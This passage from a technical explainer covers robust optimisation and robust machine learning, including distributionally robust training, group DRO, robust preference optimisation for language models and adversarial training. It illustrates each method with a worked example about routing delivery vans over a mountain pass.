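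The assumption can let the adversary choose a combination that no real model matches. Suppose the vans go out over the pass and return across a river. In a cold winter, snow blocks the pass with probability 0.3 and the river crossing stays open. In a mild winter, the pass stays open and meltwater floods the crossing with probability 0.3. Either blockage delays the vans by 100 minutes, and sending the goods by rail would add 40. The vans lose 30 minutes on average in either kind of winter, so they are the better choice. But an adversary that chooses separately for each place can combine a cold winter on the pass with a mild one at the river, which cannot happen in reality. This raises the expected loss to 60 minutes, so the company sends everything by rail.

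Schott and colleagues describe several attempts to restrain such adversaries. Some methods make the adversary pick one environment for a whole episode, such as one winter for the whole trip. This usually keeps the task possible but can miss weaknesses that only a well-timed disturbance would expose. Others limit how fast the environment can change or penalize large disturbances.

### When a plan stays consistent

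A plan is consistent over time if the planner still wants to follow it when later dates arrive. Plans made with a fixed penalty θ are consistent in this sense in the setting that Hansen and colleagues study. They compare a game in which both players commit to complete plans at the start with one in which both players choose again at every moment. When the order of moves makes no difference, both games lead to the same actions.

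Using a single radius for the whole horizon can break consistency, because relative entropy weights a deviation by the probability of the state where it occurs. Suppose the company plans Tuesday's route on Sunday, with a radius of 0.008. A storm on Monday has a probability of 0.003, and the reference probability of disruption on Tuesday is 0.10 whether or not the storm comes. On Sunday, the adversary does best by spreading its deviation over both cases, which raises the probability of disruption to about 0.14. That is just below the break-even point, so the company plans to use the pass in either case.

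Suppose the storm then arrives. If the company keeps the same set of models, the adversary no longer gains by distorting the case without a storm. It can make disruption after a storm certain, because this uses only 0.003 × log 10, or about 0.007. The company abandons the plan and sends the vans through the valley, although it has learned nothing new about the pass.

Hansen and colleagues consider two repairs. The planner can track how much deviation the original worst-case model had left for the current situation, and limit the adversary to that amount. Alternatively, the planner can set a separate limit for each date and state, as the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider recommend. This makes the set of models rectangular, but Hansen and colleagues object that enlarging an entropy-based set to make it rectangular would add an immense number of models. A fixed θ avoids the tracking,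 because the remaining deviation then depends only on the current state.

Hidden variables bring another difficulty, because the company might never observe directly whether the winter is harsh and have to infer it from the weather so far. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Robust Estimation and Control under Commitment*, discount future utility and future relative entropy at separate rates. If they do not discount relative entropy, the planner can carry out the original plan step by step, but its caution fades because the adversary's total deviation is limited and the adversary must eventually return towards the reference model. If they discount relative entropy at the same rate as utility, the caution lasts, but the planner's beliefs about the hidden variable are inconsistent from one date to the next.

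Hansen and Sargent show that a robust planner can still use the ordinary Kalman filter to estimate the hidden variables if the system is linear, costs are quadratic, relative entropy is not discounted, and the hidden variables do not enter the cost directly.

### Training against an opponent

Reinforcement learning is for problems where nobody can write down the transition probabilities. An agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its policy to raise its *return*, the total reward over an episode. To make the policy robust, researchers often train a second neural network as an opponent. In a 2017 design by Lerrel Pinto and others, the opponent pushes a simulated robot and receives the negative of the agent's reward.

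Researchers long tested such methods on a few tasks of their own choosing, which made the results hard to compare. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a common benchmark with more than sixty tasks, including walking robots, robot hands, mazes and teams of agents. A tester picks a task and then chooses what to disrupt:

- Observations: the agent receives a false state or a false reward.
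- Actions: the environment carries out something slightly different from what the agent chose.
- The environment: gravity, wind, the robot's own shape or the layout of the workspace changes.

The disruption can be random noise, a deliberate attack, a change in the robot's dynamics or an outside intervention, and it can occur at every step or only occasionally. The tester also decides whether it is present during training or appears only afterwards.

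Gu and colleagues first tested PPO and SAC, two standard learning methods, on a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. They added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observed state or to the action. Returns fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the agent had trained without noise.

Methods designed for changing conditions had trouble too. OMPO earned much lower returns when gravity and wind varied, or when the robot's torso and feet changed length, than in a stable environment. Three others, RSC, ATLA and DBC, were tested on opening a door or lifting an object while features of the scene changed together, such as the door's distance and the height of its handle. RSC, which trains on artificially altered data, kept steadier returns than ATLA, which trains against a learned opponent, and DBC, which learns to ignore irrelevant details.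 Gu and colleagues note that RSC may need to train more efficiently.

Disturbance during training can increase reward. PCRPO, a method for tasks with safety limits, earned more reward on a walking task with noise in its actions or observed safety costs than without noise. The performance of an older method, CRPO, deteriorated quickly under the same noise. When the noise affected the observed state instead, both methods earned less reward.

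Gu and colleagues also used a large language model as the opponent. It received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state for the agent to act on. Attacking every 100 steps did more damage than attacking every 500. The attacks also reduced PPO's returns on a four-legged robot more than uniform noise within the same range did, which suggests that an opponent with some knowledge of the task produces more damaging errors than random noise.

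The benchmark's results show that many methods are fragile, but they are weaker evidence about how much robust training improves on standard training. Gu and colleagues mostly tested standard and robust methods on different tasks with different disruptions, so there are few direct comparisons between the two.

### Keeping the task achievable

An opponent in reinforcement learning can be too strong for the agent to learn anything. In an example from Schott and colleagues, an agent can recover from badly corrupted observations in open country, but the same corruption makes it fall every time it tries to cross a narrow bridge. If there is no other way across, more training will not help. With a weaker opponent, the agent could cross the bridge but would learn little elsewhere.

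Schott and colleagues therefore adjust the opponent's strength to the situation. For each state and action, they compare the best return without an attack with the best return under the strongest allowed attack. An attack is *α-reward-preserving* if an agent that adapts to it can still achieve

worst-case return + α × (undisturbed return − worst-case return)

If the two returns are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, an attack must leave a return of at least 68 achievable. Setting α to 1 rules out any attack that lowers the achievable return, and setting it to 0 allows the full worst case.

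The value of α also determines how readily the agent takes a safer route. The agent switches to a safer action roughly when that action's worst-case advantage exceeds α/(1 − α) times its disadvantage in undisturbed conditions. With α at 0.6, that factor is 1.5. The valley is 1.2 worse than the pass on an average day, so the agent would choose it only if its worst-case advantage exceeded about 1.8.

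The opponent must still be limited in other ways. If the strongest attack can reduce the return of every action to the same minimum, no action is better than another in the worst case. The agent may learn to recover from disturbances, but it will not learn to avoid dangerous routes.

In a small grid world with known transition probabilities, Schott and colleagues let the opponent choose from a fairly large set of models. Ordinary robust value iteration produced an agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With α at 0.3, the agent reached the goal and still accounted for uncertainty about its moves.

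Larger problems require approximations because the best return under each possible attack is unknown. Schott and colleagues train a network to predict the return for each strength of attack, using a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of one ideally adapted to the attack. At each step, a separate procedure picks the direction of the attack. In the main version, it shifts the observation in the direction that most lowers the predicted value of the agent's next action. The opponent then finds the largest of 40 candidate strengths at which the predicted return stays above the threshold, and draws the actual strength at random, nearly always below that maximum.

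They tested the method on HalfCheetah, starting from an agent with 20 million steps of ordinary training. They trained it for another 30 million steps against different opponents and then measured its return without attacks and under attacks of several fixed strengths. Each setting had three training runs.

| Opponent during training | Return without attack | Return under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed strength | Lower than with the reward-preserving opponent | High near the training strength, with little benefit at much weaker or stronger attacks |
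| Random strength up to a limit | Lower than with the reward-preserving opponent | Good over a wider range, but lower than with the reward-preserving opponent |
| Reward-preserving, α = 0.6 | Highest of the three | Highest across the range in the main test |

Values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 all worked well. The reward-preserving agent was still among the best in most settings under two other methods of choosing the attack's direction, one of them random. Some agents trained against attacks of a particular strength slightly outperformed it at that strength but did worse than it without attacks or under stronger ones.

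Schott and colleagues publish the returns as curves, which show this ranking more reliably than the exact size of the gain. They chose α and the limits on attack strength by comparing returns on the same task, which may favour their method. They also used three runs per setting, which is few for reinforcement learning. All the attacks in the HalfCheetah experiments altered the agent's observations. They leave attacks on the dynamics, the kind of error that the robust Bellman equation addresses, to future work.

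## Training for shifted data

A company that trains a model to predict closures of the pass has to set thousands of parameters, whereas in the earlier examples it only had to choose between two routes. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) can handle this larger problem too. With a relative-entropy penalty, the only change to ordinary training is that examples on which the model does badly get more weight.

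For n training examples with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the closed form of the multiplier rule, written for losses, is

R = θ log[(1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/θ)]

Ordinary training follows the average slope of the individual losses. The slope of R is a weighted average of the same slopes, and the weights are the worst-case probabilities, which are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/θ). The training loop is therefore:

1. Take a batch of examples and compute the model's loss on each.
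2. Compute exp(loss/θ) for each example, and divide by the total so that the weights add up to one.
3. Hold the weights fixed and move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the weighted loss.
4. Repeat with a new batch.

Classifiers usually train on the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the correct answer. The weight is then proportional to p^(−1/θ), or simply to 1/p when θ is 1. For a batch of four mornings, the weights are:

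| Probability given to the correct answer | Log loss | Ordinary weight | Weight at θ = 5 | Weight at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

At θ = 1, the fourth morning has almost three quarters of the influence on the next step. The formula gives it this weight whether the morning was a kind of storm that the model has neglected or a clerk entered the wrong outcome.

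Small batches weaken the adversary, because it can only shift weight within a batch. With one example per batch, the weight is always one and the loop is ordinary training. A builder can avoid this by dividing exp(loss/θ) by a running average over many recent batches instead of the current batch's total.

Training with other forms of DRO is harder because the adversary's best reply has no simple formula. *DRO* (2025), which introduces a Python library for these methods, attributes their limited adoption to a lack of general-purpose software. It notes that solving popular Wasserstein versions exactly often takes a lot of computation, even when the model is linear.

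### When every mistake costs the same

People who use a classifier often care only about how many cases it gets wrong. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let e be the error rate on the training data. A share e of the terms in the average then equal exp(1/θ) and the rest equal 1, so

R = θ log(1 + e(exp(1/θ) − 1))

Because exp(1/θ) is greater than 1, R rises with e at every θ, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate also has the lowest robust score. At θ = 0.2, for example, an error rate of 5 per cent gives a score of 0.42 and one of 8 per cent gives 0.51. A smaller θ raises both scores without changing their order.

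In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied worst-case error when there is a hard limit on how far the data distribution can shift. They proved that tuning a classifier by its worst-case error rate within that limit selects the same settings as tuning it by its ordinary error rate. The proof covers limits measured by relative entropy, chi-squared and every other measure in the family built on ratios of probabilities. The only exception is a limit so loose that an adversary can push the worst-case error rate to 100 per cent, at which point that rate no longer distinguishes between classifiers.

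The ranking of the vans' two routes could reverse because a disruption did much more harm on the pass than in the valley. Here every mistake has a loss of 1, so the adversary can only make mistakes more common, which is easier with a classifier that already makes more of them.

Training on the log loss does not remove the problem. Suppose the pass closes on a share π of mornings with a given forecast, and the model is flexible enough to predict any probability s for that forecast. Robust training then minimises

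π s^(−1/θ) + (1 − π)(1 − s)^(−1/θ)

Setting the slope to zero gives

s/(1 − s) = [π/(1 − π)]^(θ/(1+θ))

If π is 0.8, the odds of closure are 4 to 1, and a model trained the ordinary way predicts 0.8. Robust training at θ = 1 takes the square root of the odds, giving 2 to 1, so the model predicts two thirds. A smaller θ moves the prediction closer to one half but never past it, so the robust model predicts "closed" on exactly the same mornings as the ordinary model, with less confidence. Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for many common training losses, assuming that the model can represent any function and that the builder knows the training distribution exactly.

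The result depends on a threshold of one half, which suits a user for whom both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The routing company should switch from the pass to the valley once the probability of disruption exceeds 1/7. If the true probability for some forecast is 0.05, robust training at θ = 1 predicts 0.19, which is high enough to send the vans through the valley. When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, robust training can change what the company does even though it leaves every "open" or "closed" label the same.

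Real models can't represent every function, so robust and ordinary training may produce different labels in practice. Hu and colleagues show that, for models with a single numerical output, any solution reached by robust training is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more. With a relative-entropy penalty, the steeper loss is exp(ℓ/θ). If ℓ is the log loss and θ is 1, this is the exponential loss, a standard alternative, plus a constant. The switch makes the classifier more sensitive to mislabelled examples and gives no particular reason to expect fewer errors on shifted data. Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification it does more harm than good. They are less negative about regression, where the builder can use the same loss for training and testing, so a steeper loss may protect against shift if the data contain no outliers.

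### Shifting groups instead of single examples

Hu and colleagues propose adding assumptions about how the distribution can shift. One simple assumption is that the data consist of groups whose proportions may change, while the distribution within each group stays the same. The adversary can then make snowy mornings more common, but it can't select only the snowy mornings that the model gets wrong.

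Suppose 10 per cent of mornings are snowy. Classifier A is wrong on 4 per cent of clear mornings and 30 per cent of snowy ones, or 6.6 per cent overall. Classifier B is wrong on 8 per cent of clear mornings and 10 per cent of snowy ones, or 8.2 per cent overall. A ranks first at every θ against an adversary who can reweight individual mornings. If the adversary can only reweight the two groups, the ranking depends on the average loss in each group and can change. At θ = 0.1, A scores 0.121 and B scores 0.082, so B is the robust choice. B remains the better choice up to about θ = 0.25, above which A is better.

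*Group DRO* removes the penalty and scores a model by its average loss in its worst group. In the example, that is 30 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B. A common way to train for this is to keep one weight per group and repeat these steps:

1. Compute the average loss of each group in the current batch.
2. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of a small constant times its loss, and rescale the weights to add up to one.
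3. Move the parameters a small step to lower the weighted sum of the group losses.

Groups that continue to have high losses gain weight until the model improves on them.

Grouping the data changes which classifier is best only if the groups conflict, meaning that no single model is best for all of them. If the input reveals the group and the model is flexible enough, one model can predict as well as possible on both snowy and clear mornings, and is then optimal for every mixture of the two. The groups conflict when the model is too simple to fit both, or when similar inputs need different answers in different groups and the input doesn't reveal the group.

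Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that simply applying group DRO to large neural networks fails. Such a network can fit every training example, including the rare ones, so its training loss is close to zero in every group and the adversary has no high-loss group to emphasise. The network may have learned a general rule for clear mornings but memorised the few snowy ones, and the difference appears only on new data. The same thing can happen in the loop that weights single examples, because the weights become nearly equal once every loss is nearly zero.

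Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training data so closely. They used either a stronger than usual penalty on large parameters or *early stopping*, which ends training before the network has memorised the data. Combined with group DRO, this raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high. Good average accuracy on new data didn't require such strong regularisation on these tasks, so a builder who tunes a network for average accuracy alone may use too little.

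Later comparisons on tabular data (rows of recorded features) have been less favourable to robust training. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022), Gardner, Popović and Schmidt compared more than 340,000 model configurations on eight datasets. Tree-based models trained in the ordinary way were competitive across subgroups with methods designed for robustness or fairness. This is compatible with the gains Sagawa and colleagues found, which came from neural networks on images and text. For tabular data, though, it makes sense to try a tree-based model before robust training.

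### Robust training on real tables

Gardner and colleagues' comparison used known subgroups. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 22 methods on five datasets to see what happens when a model moves to a new place or year. Three datasets came from the US census, and the tasks were to predict whether someone earned at least 50,000 dollars, had changed address or had public health insurance. The other two tasks were to predict whether a road accident was severe and whether a taxi ride lasted at least half an hour.

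They first asked how much of each loss in accuracy came from covariate shift and how much from concept shift. Inputs that occur in only the old or only the new data can't be compared directly, so they used a method that compares the two datasets on a *shared distribution*. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the old and new data, the shared distribution gives x a weight proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is large only where both are large. The method then moves from the old data to the new in three steps. It changes the inputs from the old distribution to the shared one, then changes the relation between input and outcome, and then changes the inputs from the shared distribution to the new one.

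Suppose that 20 per cent of forecasts are snowy and the rest are clear. The closure model is wrong on 20 per cent of mornings with a snowy forecast and 2 per cent of mornings with a clear one. The next winter, half of the forecasts are snowy. The road authority has also changed its policy, so the model is now wrong on 40 per cent of mornings with a snowy forecast.

| Step | Error rate before | Error rate after | Cause |
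|---|---|---|---|
| Old inputs to shared inputs | 5.6% | 7.7% | Covariate shift |
| Old policy to new policy, on shared inputs | 7.7% | 14.0% | Concept shift |
| Shared inputs to new inputs | 14.0% | 21.0% | Covariate shift |

Here concept shift accounts for 6.3 of the 15.4 points lost, or 41 per cent.

Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to concept shift in 80 per cent of the 169 pairs of old and new real data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In a more detailed count, concept shift explained over half of the loss in 87 per cent of the pairs and over 60 per cent of the loss in 70 per cent of them. They suspect that missing variables are the reason. A photograph contains most of the information needed to name the object in it, but a row of census data leaves out local economic conditions that affect a person's income.

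The researchers then examined seven shifts closely. They ran each method with 200 combinations of settings and chose the best one using held-out data from the old distribution. The DRO methods included chi-squared sets, group DRO and a method that minimises the average loss over the worst share of examples. The table gives the drop in accuracy for XGBoost, a popular method that adds together many small decision trees.

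| Shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift | Was DRO competitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | No |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | Yes |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | Yes |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | No |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | No |
| Public insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | No |
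| Income, younger to older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | Yes |

DRO did well under two shifts that were mostly changes of concept and one that was purely a change of inputs, so the kind of shift does not explain where it worked. Tree methods were competitive in six of the seven cases. This was probably because they had fitted the old data better, since they lost about as much accuracy as other methods when the data shifted.

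High accuracy on the old data also did not reliably predict accuracy on the new data. Across all methods and settings, a linear fit between the two explained between 4 and 75 per cent of the variation in the six natural shifts and 84 per cent in the artificial one. DRO improved notably when Liu and colleagues chose its settings using a sample from the new distribution, but so did the tree methods.

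This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversary, because all the DRO methods used a neural network as the underlying model, while the methods for unbalanced or unfair data used XGBoost. Group DRO also needed named groups, and the study used sex in the census tasks and hour of day in the traffic tasks. An adversary that can only change the proportions of men and women does little to prepare a model trained on Californian data for use in Puerto Rico.

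Later work separates these effects. Namkoong's project slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, describe an analysis of 10,000 DRO models that varied the underlying model, the measure of deviation, the radius and the method of choosing settings. The type of model mattered most, and trees performed much better than the others. The effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent across prediction tasks, and DRO was unreliable even for accuracy in the worst state. *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, an expanded version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion. Its July 2024 revision covers 60,000 configurations on the five datasets and finds robust methods no better than ordinary ones. The August 2025 revision finds the same with 90,000 configurations on eight datasets. Namkoong's CV (2025) lists the study as in second-round review at *Management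 Science*, with the new title *Rethinking distribution shifts*.

One explanation is that the adversary prepared the models for the wrong shift. Namkoong compares the worst-case distribution from a DRO model trained on California with data from real states, and finds that it resembles none of them. In another test, the researchers trained tree models on the worst-case distribution produced by relative-entropy DRO for the insurance task. Accuracy in the worst of 50 states improved, but overall accuracy dropped a lot. Restricting the adversary to the variables that had shifted most was not a reliable fix either, because performance varied widely with the variables chosen.

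In the study's main example, better data improved accuracy more than a better adversary did. The largest change of concept between California and Puerto Rico affected graduates in occupations such as business, law and education, where language matters, but the census table did not include language. After the researchers added a variable for English proficiency, XGBoost lost 2.1 points of accuracy instead of 10.3. The same variable made no significant difference when they applied the Californian model to South Dakota. Extra data from the new place also helped, and 250 labelled examples from the affected group improved accuracy more than 250 chosen at random. Liu and colleagues present this as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis, and the approach needs some data from the new place to identify who is affected.

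Repairing a model after a shift requires data from deployment, and that requirement is the best remaining argument for distributionally robust optimization (DRO) on tabular data. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a project in which covariate and concept shift together substantially reduced accuracy. The researchers could repair the model because they still had access to deployment data, but the paper points out that others often don't. A company entering a new market, for instance, has to release its model before it has any local data.

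Robust training can also help when the changes it trains against are the kind that actually occur. Namkoong's slides give the example of an auto-complete service. If it works badly for a minority of users, some of them leave, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the service gets worse for those who stay. The main danger is a change in the proportion of data from each kind of user, which DRO takes into account. In this setting, DRO kept performance more even over time.

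### Language models trained on preferences

Developers of language models often collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask a person or another model which is better, and train on the choices. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they fit a reward model to the choices and then train the language model to earn a high reward. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) leaves out the reward model. Its loss for one pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) and

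m = β [ log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ]

Here π(·) is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π_ref(·) is the probability under the reference policy, and β is the KL coefficient. The margin m is positive when training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, compared with the reference policy.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) treats each training example as a prompt, two answers and a judgement of which is better, and lets an adversary change their joint distribution. All of these can shift in use, because new users ask about different subjects, the trained model writes answers unlike those in the data, and people from another region or generation prefer different answers.

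One of their two methods, KLDPO, limits the adversary by relative entropy, so it weights pairs by exp(loss/θ) as before. In ordinary DPO, a pair's influence on the model is proportional to σ(−m), which is 0.05 when m is 3 and 0.95 when m is −3. At θ = 1, the extra weight changes this factor to exp(−m), before rescaling, which is still 0.05 when m is 3 but 20 when m is −3. Pairs that the model ranks the wrong way can therefore dominate training. The other method, WDPO, uses Wasserstein distance, so its adversary can alter the pairs themselves. Both problems are too hard to solve exactly for large models, so Xu and colleagues train with approximations.

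They also prove that, for a simplified class of policies, the error in the robust policy's parameters shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the more usual rate of n^(−1/2).

Robust versions of RLHF can apply the same weighting at two points. The reward model trains on a loss of the same form, which gives more weight to pairs it ranks wrongly. When the language model trains against the reward, the adversary can give more weight to prompts where the model gets low reward. Xu and colleagues credit Mandal and others with robust versions of both RLHF and DPO in 2025, using sets that limit the total probability the adversary can move.

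Xu and colleagues motivate their methods with a model that learns from one population and then serves another that prefers the opposite answer. The earlier formula for log loss shows that the relative-entropy version can weaken the learned preference but not reverse it. If 80 per cent of judges prefer the first of two answers, a sufficiently flexible policy trained with θ = 1 behaves as if two thirds did. As θ shrinks, the policy approaches indifference. Ordinary DPO would reach the same policy with β multiplied by (1 + θ)/θ, so at θ = 1 the adversary has the same effect as doubling β. No other ambiguity set that contains the training distribution could reverse the preference either.

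Real policies share parameters across prompts, so reweighting can still improve answers to prompts that get little weight in ordinary training. But when two populations want opposite answers to the same prompt, the model needs information about which population it is serving, much as the income model needed information about English.

Developers who know which population each judgement came from can group the judgements by population. Xu and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Ramesh and others that computes a separate DPO loss for each group and trains the model against the worst-case weighting of those losses. Another method, by Chakraborty and others, learns several reward functions for different parts of the population and trains the model to do well for the worst-served part. KLDPO and WDPO need no group labels, so they are easier to apply to existing datasets.

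Without group labels, KLDPO cannot distinguish an unusual preference from a careless judgement, since both produce a high loss. Giving such pairs more weight helps if they represent a neglected group but does harm if they are errors. Other researchers have designed robust forms of DPO for corrupted judgements, where it is often sensible to give surprising pairs less weight. To choose between these methods, a developer has to know whether disagreement in the data is mostly noise.

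In their main realistic test, Xu and colleagues trained Llama models with about one, three and eight billion parameters on prompts from HelpSteer2, a public dataset. The preferences came from a reward model, ArmoRM, instead of people. The researchers then tested the models on different objectives, taken from a public leaderboard for language models. They report that standard DPO deteriorated when the training and test objectives differed, and that both robust methods consistently outperformed it.

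The test shifted the judgements of which answers were good, while the adversary could also change the prompts and the answers. The adversary's changes were not based on any information about the direction of the test's shift, and a small radius around ArmoRM's preferences may not include the leaderboard's objectives. If so, KLDPO's advantage could come from staying closer to the reference policy, which a developer can achieve more easily by raising β. Comparing KLDPO with standard DPO at several larger values of β would show how much the adversary adds.

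## Training against adversarial inputs

KLDPO's adversary can only change how much each training example counts, whereas someone who tampers with a system's inputs changes the examples themselves. *Adversarial training* prepares a model for this by applying a worst-case rule to one input at a time. An inner search looks for the small change to an input that raises the model's loss most, and an outer step then adjusts the model to lower its loss on the altered input. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, give the standard formula, which they credit to Aleksander Madry and others:

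minimise over w the average of { max over δ in Δ of ℓ(w; x + δ, y) }

Here w stands for the model's parameters, x for the input, y for the correct answer and Δ for the set of changes the attacker may make. In much of the work on images, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most a fixed amount, ε.

### A case that needs no search

Suppose the routing company's closure model is linear. It takes two readings, snow and frost, scores each morning as 2 × snow + 1 × frost, and predicts a closure when the score is positive. A morning with readings (1, 0.5) scores 2.5. An attacker who can shift each reading by at most 0.3 reduces the score most by lowering both readings, to (0.7, 0.2), which gives a score of 1.6. In general, an attacker who can shift each reading by at most ε can lower the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which here is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

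A model with weights (1, 3) also gives this morning a score of 2.5, but the same attacker can lower it to 1.3. The two models have the same ordinary loss on this morning, but adversarial training favours the first.

The outer step changes each weight in proportion to its reading. With the altered readings, it raises the snow weight 3.5 times as much as the frost weight, compared with twice as much if it used the clean readings. If the attacker could shift each reading by 0.6, the frost reading would become −0.1 and the step would lower the frost weight. Adversarial training therefore tends to discard features that an attacker can reverse, even when they are informative on clean data, which is one way it can reduce clean accuracy.

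The sum of the weights also helps explain why changes too small to see can fool an image classifier. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each has a weight of only 0.01, shifting every number by 3 per cent of its range moves the score by almost 1.

The penalty on the weights depends on how the attacker is limited. If the straight-line distance between the clean and altered readings may be at most 0.3, the attacker can lower the score by up to 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result for linear regression with squared error, where a small Wasserstein radius adds a penalty proportional to the size of the weights times the model's average absolute error.

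### Searching for the worst change

No such formula exists for a neural network in general, so the training loop has to search. The usual method is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD (although here the search climbs the loss):

1. Start from a random point within the allowed changes.
2. Compute how the loss responds to each input value, and move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
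3. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, often ten times or more, then update the model on the altered input.

Each repetition of the search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) write in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Even with this extra computation, the search may miss the worst change to the input.

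### Charging the attacker for distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, found conditions under which the search does succeed. They replaced the hard limit with a penalty of θ times c(z, z₀), the cost of moving an example from z₀ to z, usually the squared distance. Their starting point is the Wasserstein version of the penalty rule,

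max over p of { E_p[ℓ(z)] − θ W(p, q) }

where q is the distribution of the training data and W(p, q) is the Wasserstein distance with c as the cost of each move. To pick p and reach it as cheaply as possible, the adversary needs a plan that says where each example goes. The best plan maximises the average of ℓ(z) − θ c(z, z₀) over all the moves. It has to start from the training data, but nothing restricts where the examples end up, so the adversary can choose the best destination for each one separately:

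E_q[ max over z of { ℓ(z) − θ c(z, z₀) } ]

This is the calculation that moved the five recorded mornings earlier, with one search per training example. The adversary can also move examples further where a move does the most harm, whereas a hard limit per input sets the same maximum distance for every example.

Each search is easy if the penalty curves more sharply than the loss, because the loss minus the penalty then has a single peak, which any method that keeps climbing will reach. For the closure model with log loss and squared distance, this holds when θ is above 0.625. At θ = 1, the attacker moves the readings by a distance of 0.105, which lowers the score to 2.26. At θ = 0.48, there are two peaks. A search that climbs from the clean readings stops at the lower peak, which has a height of 0.106 and lies at a distance of 0.36, where the model still predicts a closure. The higher peak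 has a height of 0.185 and lies at a distance of 2.09, where the model predicts an open road.

Solving the inner problem also gives a certificate. An adversary with a Wasserstein radius of η would pay at most θη in penalties, so adding that amount to the penalised loss gives an upper limit:

worst average loss within η ≤ θη + average penalised loss + sampling error

For this one morning at θ = 1, the penalised loss is 0.088. With η at 0.09, the square of 0.3, the certificate is 0.178. Moving the readings by the full 0.3 produces a loss of 0.149, so the certificate is slightly loose. It is exact when η is 0.011, the squared distance that the adversary moves the readings at θ = 1.

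Sinha and colleagues warn that the certificate's sampling error may be too large for security-critical uses, though a builder can drop that term by certifying one particular set of test examples. The certificate also requires the loss to vary smoothly with the input. Many networks use the ReLU function, which has a kink at zero, and finding the worst change to their inputs is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Sinha and colleagues therefore used a smooth alternative. In their test on handwritten digits, the inner problem had a single peak for 98 per cent of the training images. Their method matched or beat other defences against imperceptible changes but did worse against large ones, for which θ has to be too small for the guarantee to hold.

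### Penalising disagreement

The standard formula trains only on altered inputs. Zhang and colleagues wanted a separate term for performance on clean ones. They divide the errors under attack into inputs that the model gets wrong anyway and inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their method, TRADES, minimises the average of

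ℓ(f(x), y) + a × max over allowed x′ of KL(f(x′) ‖ f(x))

where f(x) is the set of probabilities that the model predicts for input x, and a is a weight that the builder chooses. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the second term in this way, as relative entropy. Zhang and colleagues also allow other measures of disagreement.

For the morning with readings (1, 0.5), the closure model predicts a closure with probability 0.92, and the attacker can reduce this to 0.83. The relative entropy between the two predictions is 0.046, and the loss on the clean readings is 0.079. The total is 0.125 when a is 1 and 0.356 when a is 6, so increasing a makes training concentrate more on keeping the prediction stable. The relative entropy does not depend on the correct answer, so unlabelled data can help to reduce it.

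Zhang and colleagues use an extreme example to show why the two terms can conflict. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer alternates from one strip of width ε to the next. A classifier that has learned the answer for every strip makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker who can move the input by ε can make it wrong every time. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. TRADES approaches the first classifier as *a* goes to zero and the second as *a* grows. The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where raising *a* from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under a 20-step attack from 49 to 57 per cent and reduced clean accuracy from 89 to 85 per cent.

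### When the training attack is too weak

The outer step can only correct the errors that the inner search finds. In TRADES, the inner search looks for a nearby input where the model's prediction differs most from its prediction on the clean input. At the clean input itself, this difference is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so a search that began there would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a tiny random shift to the input first.

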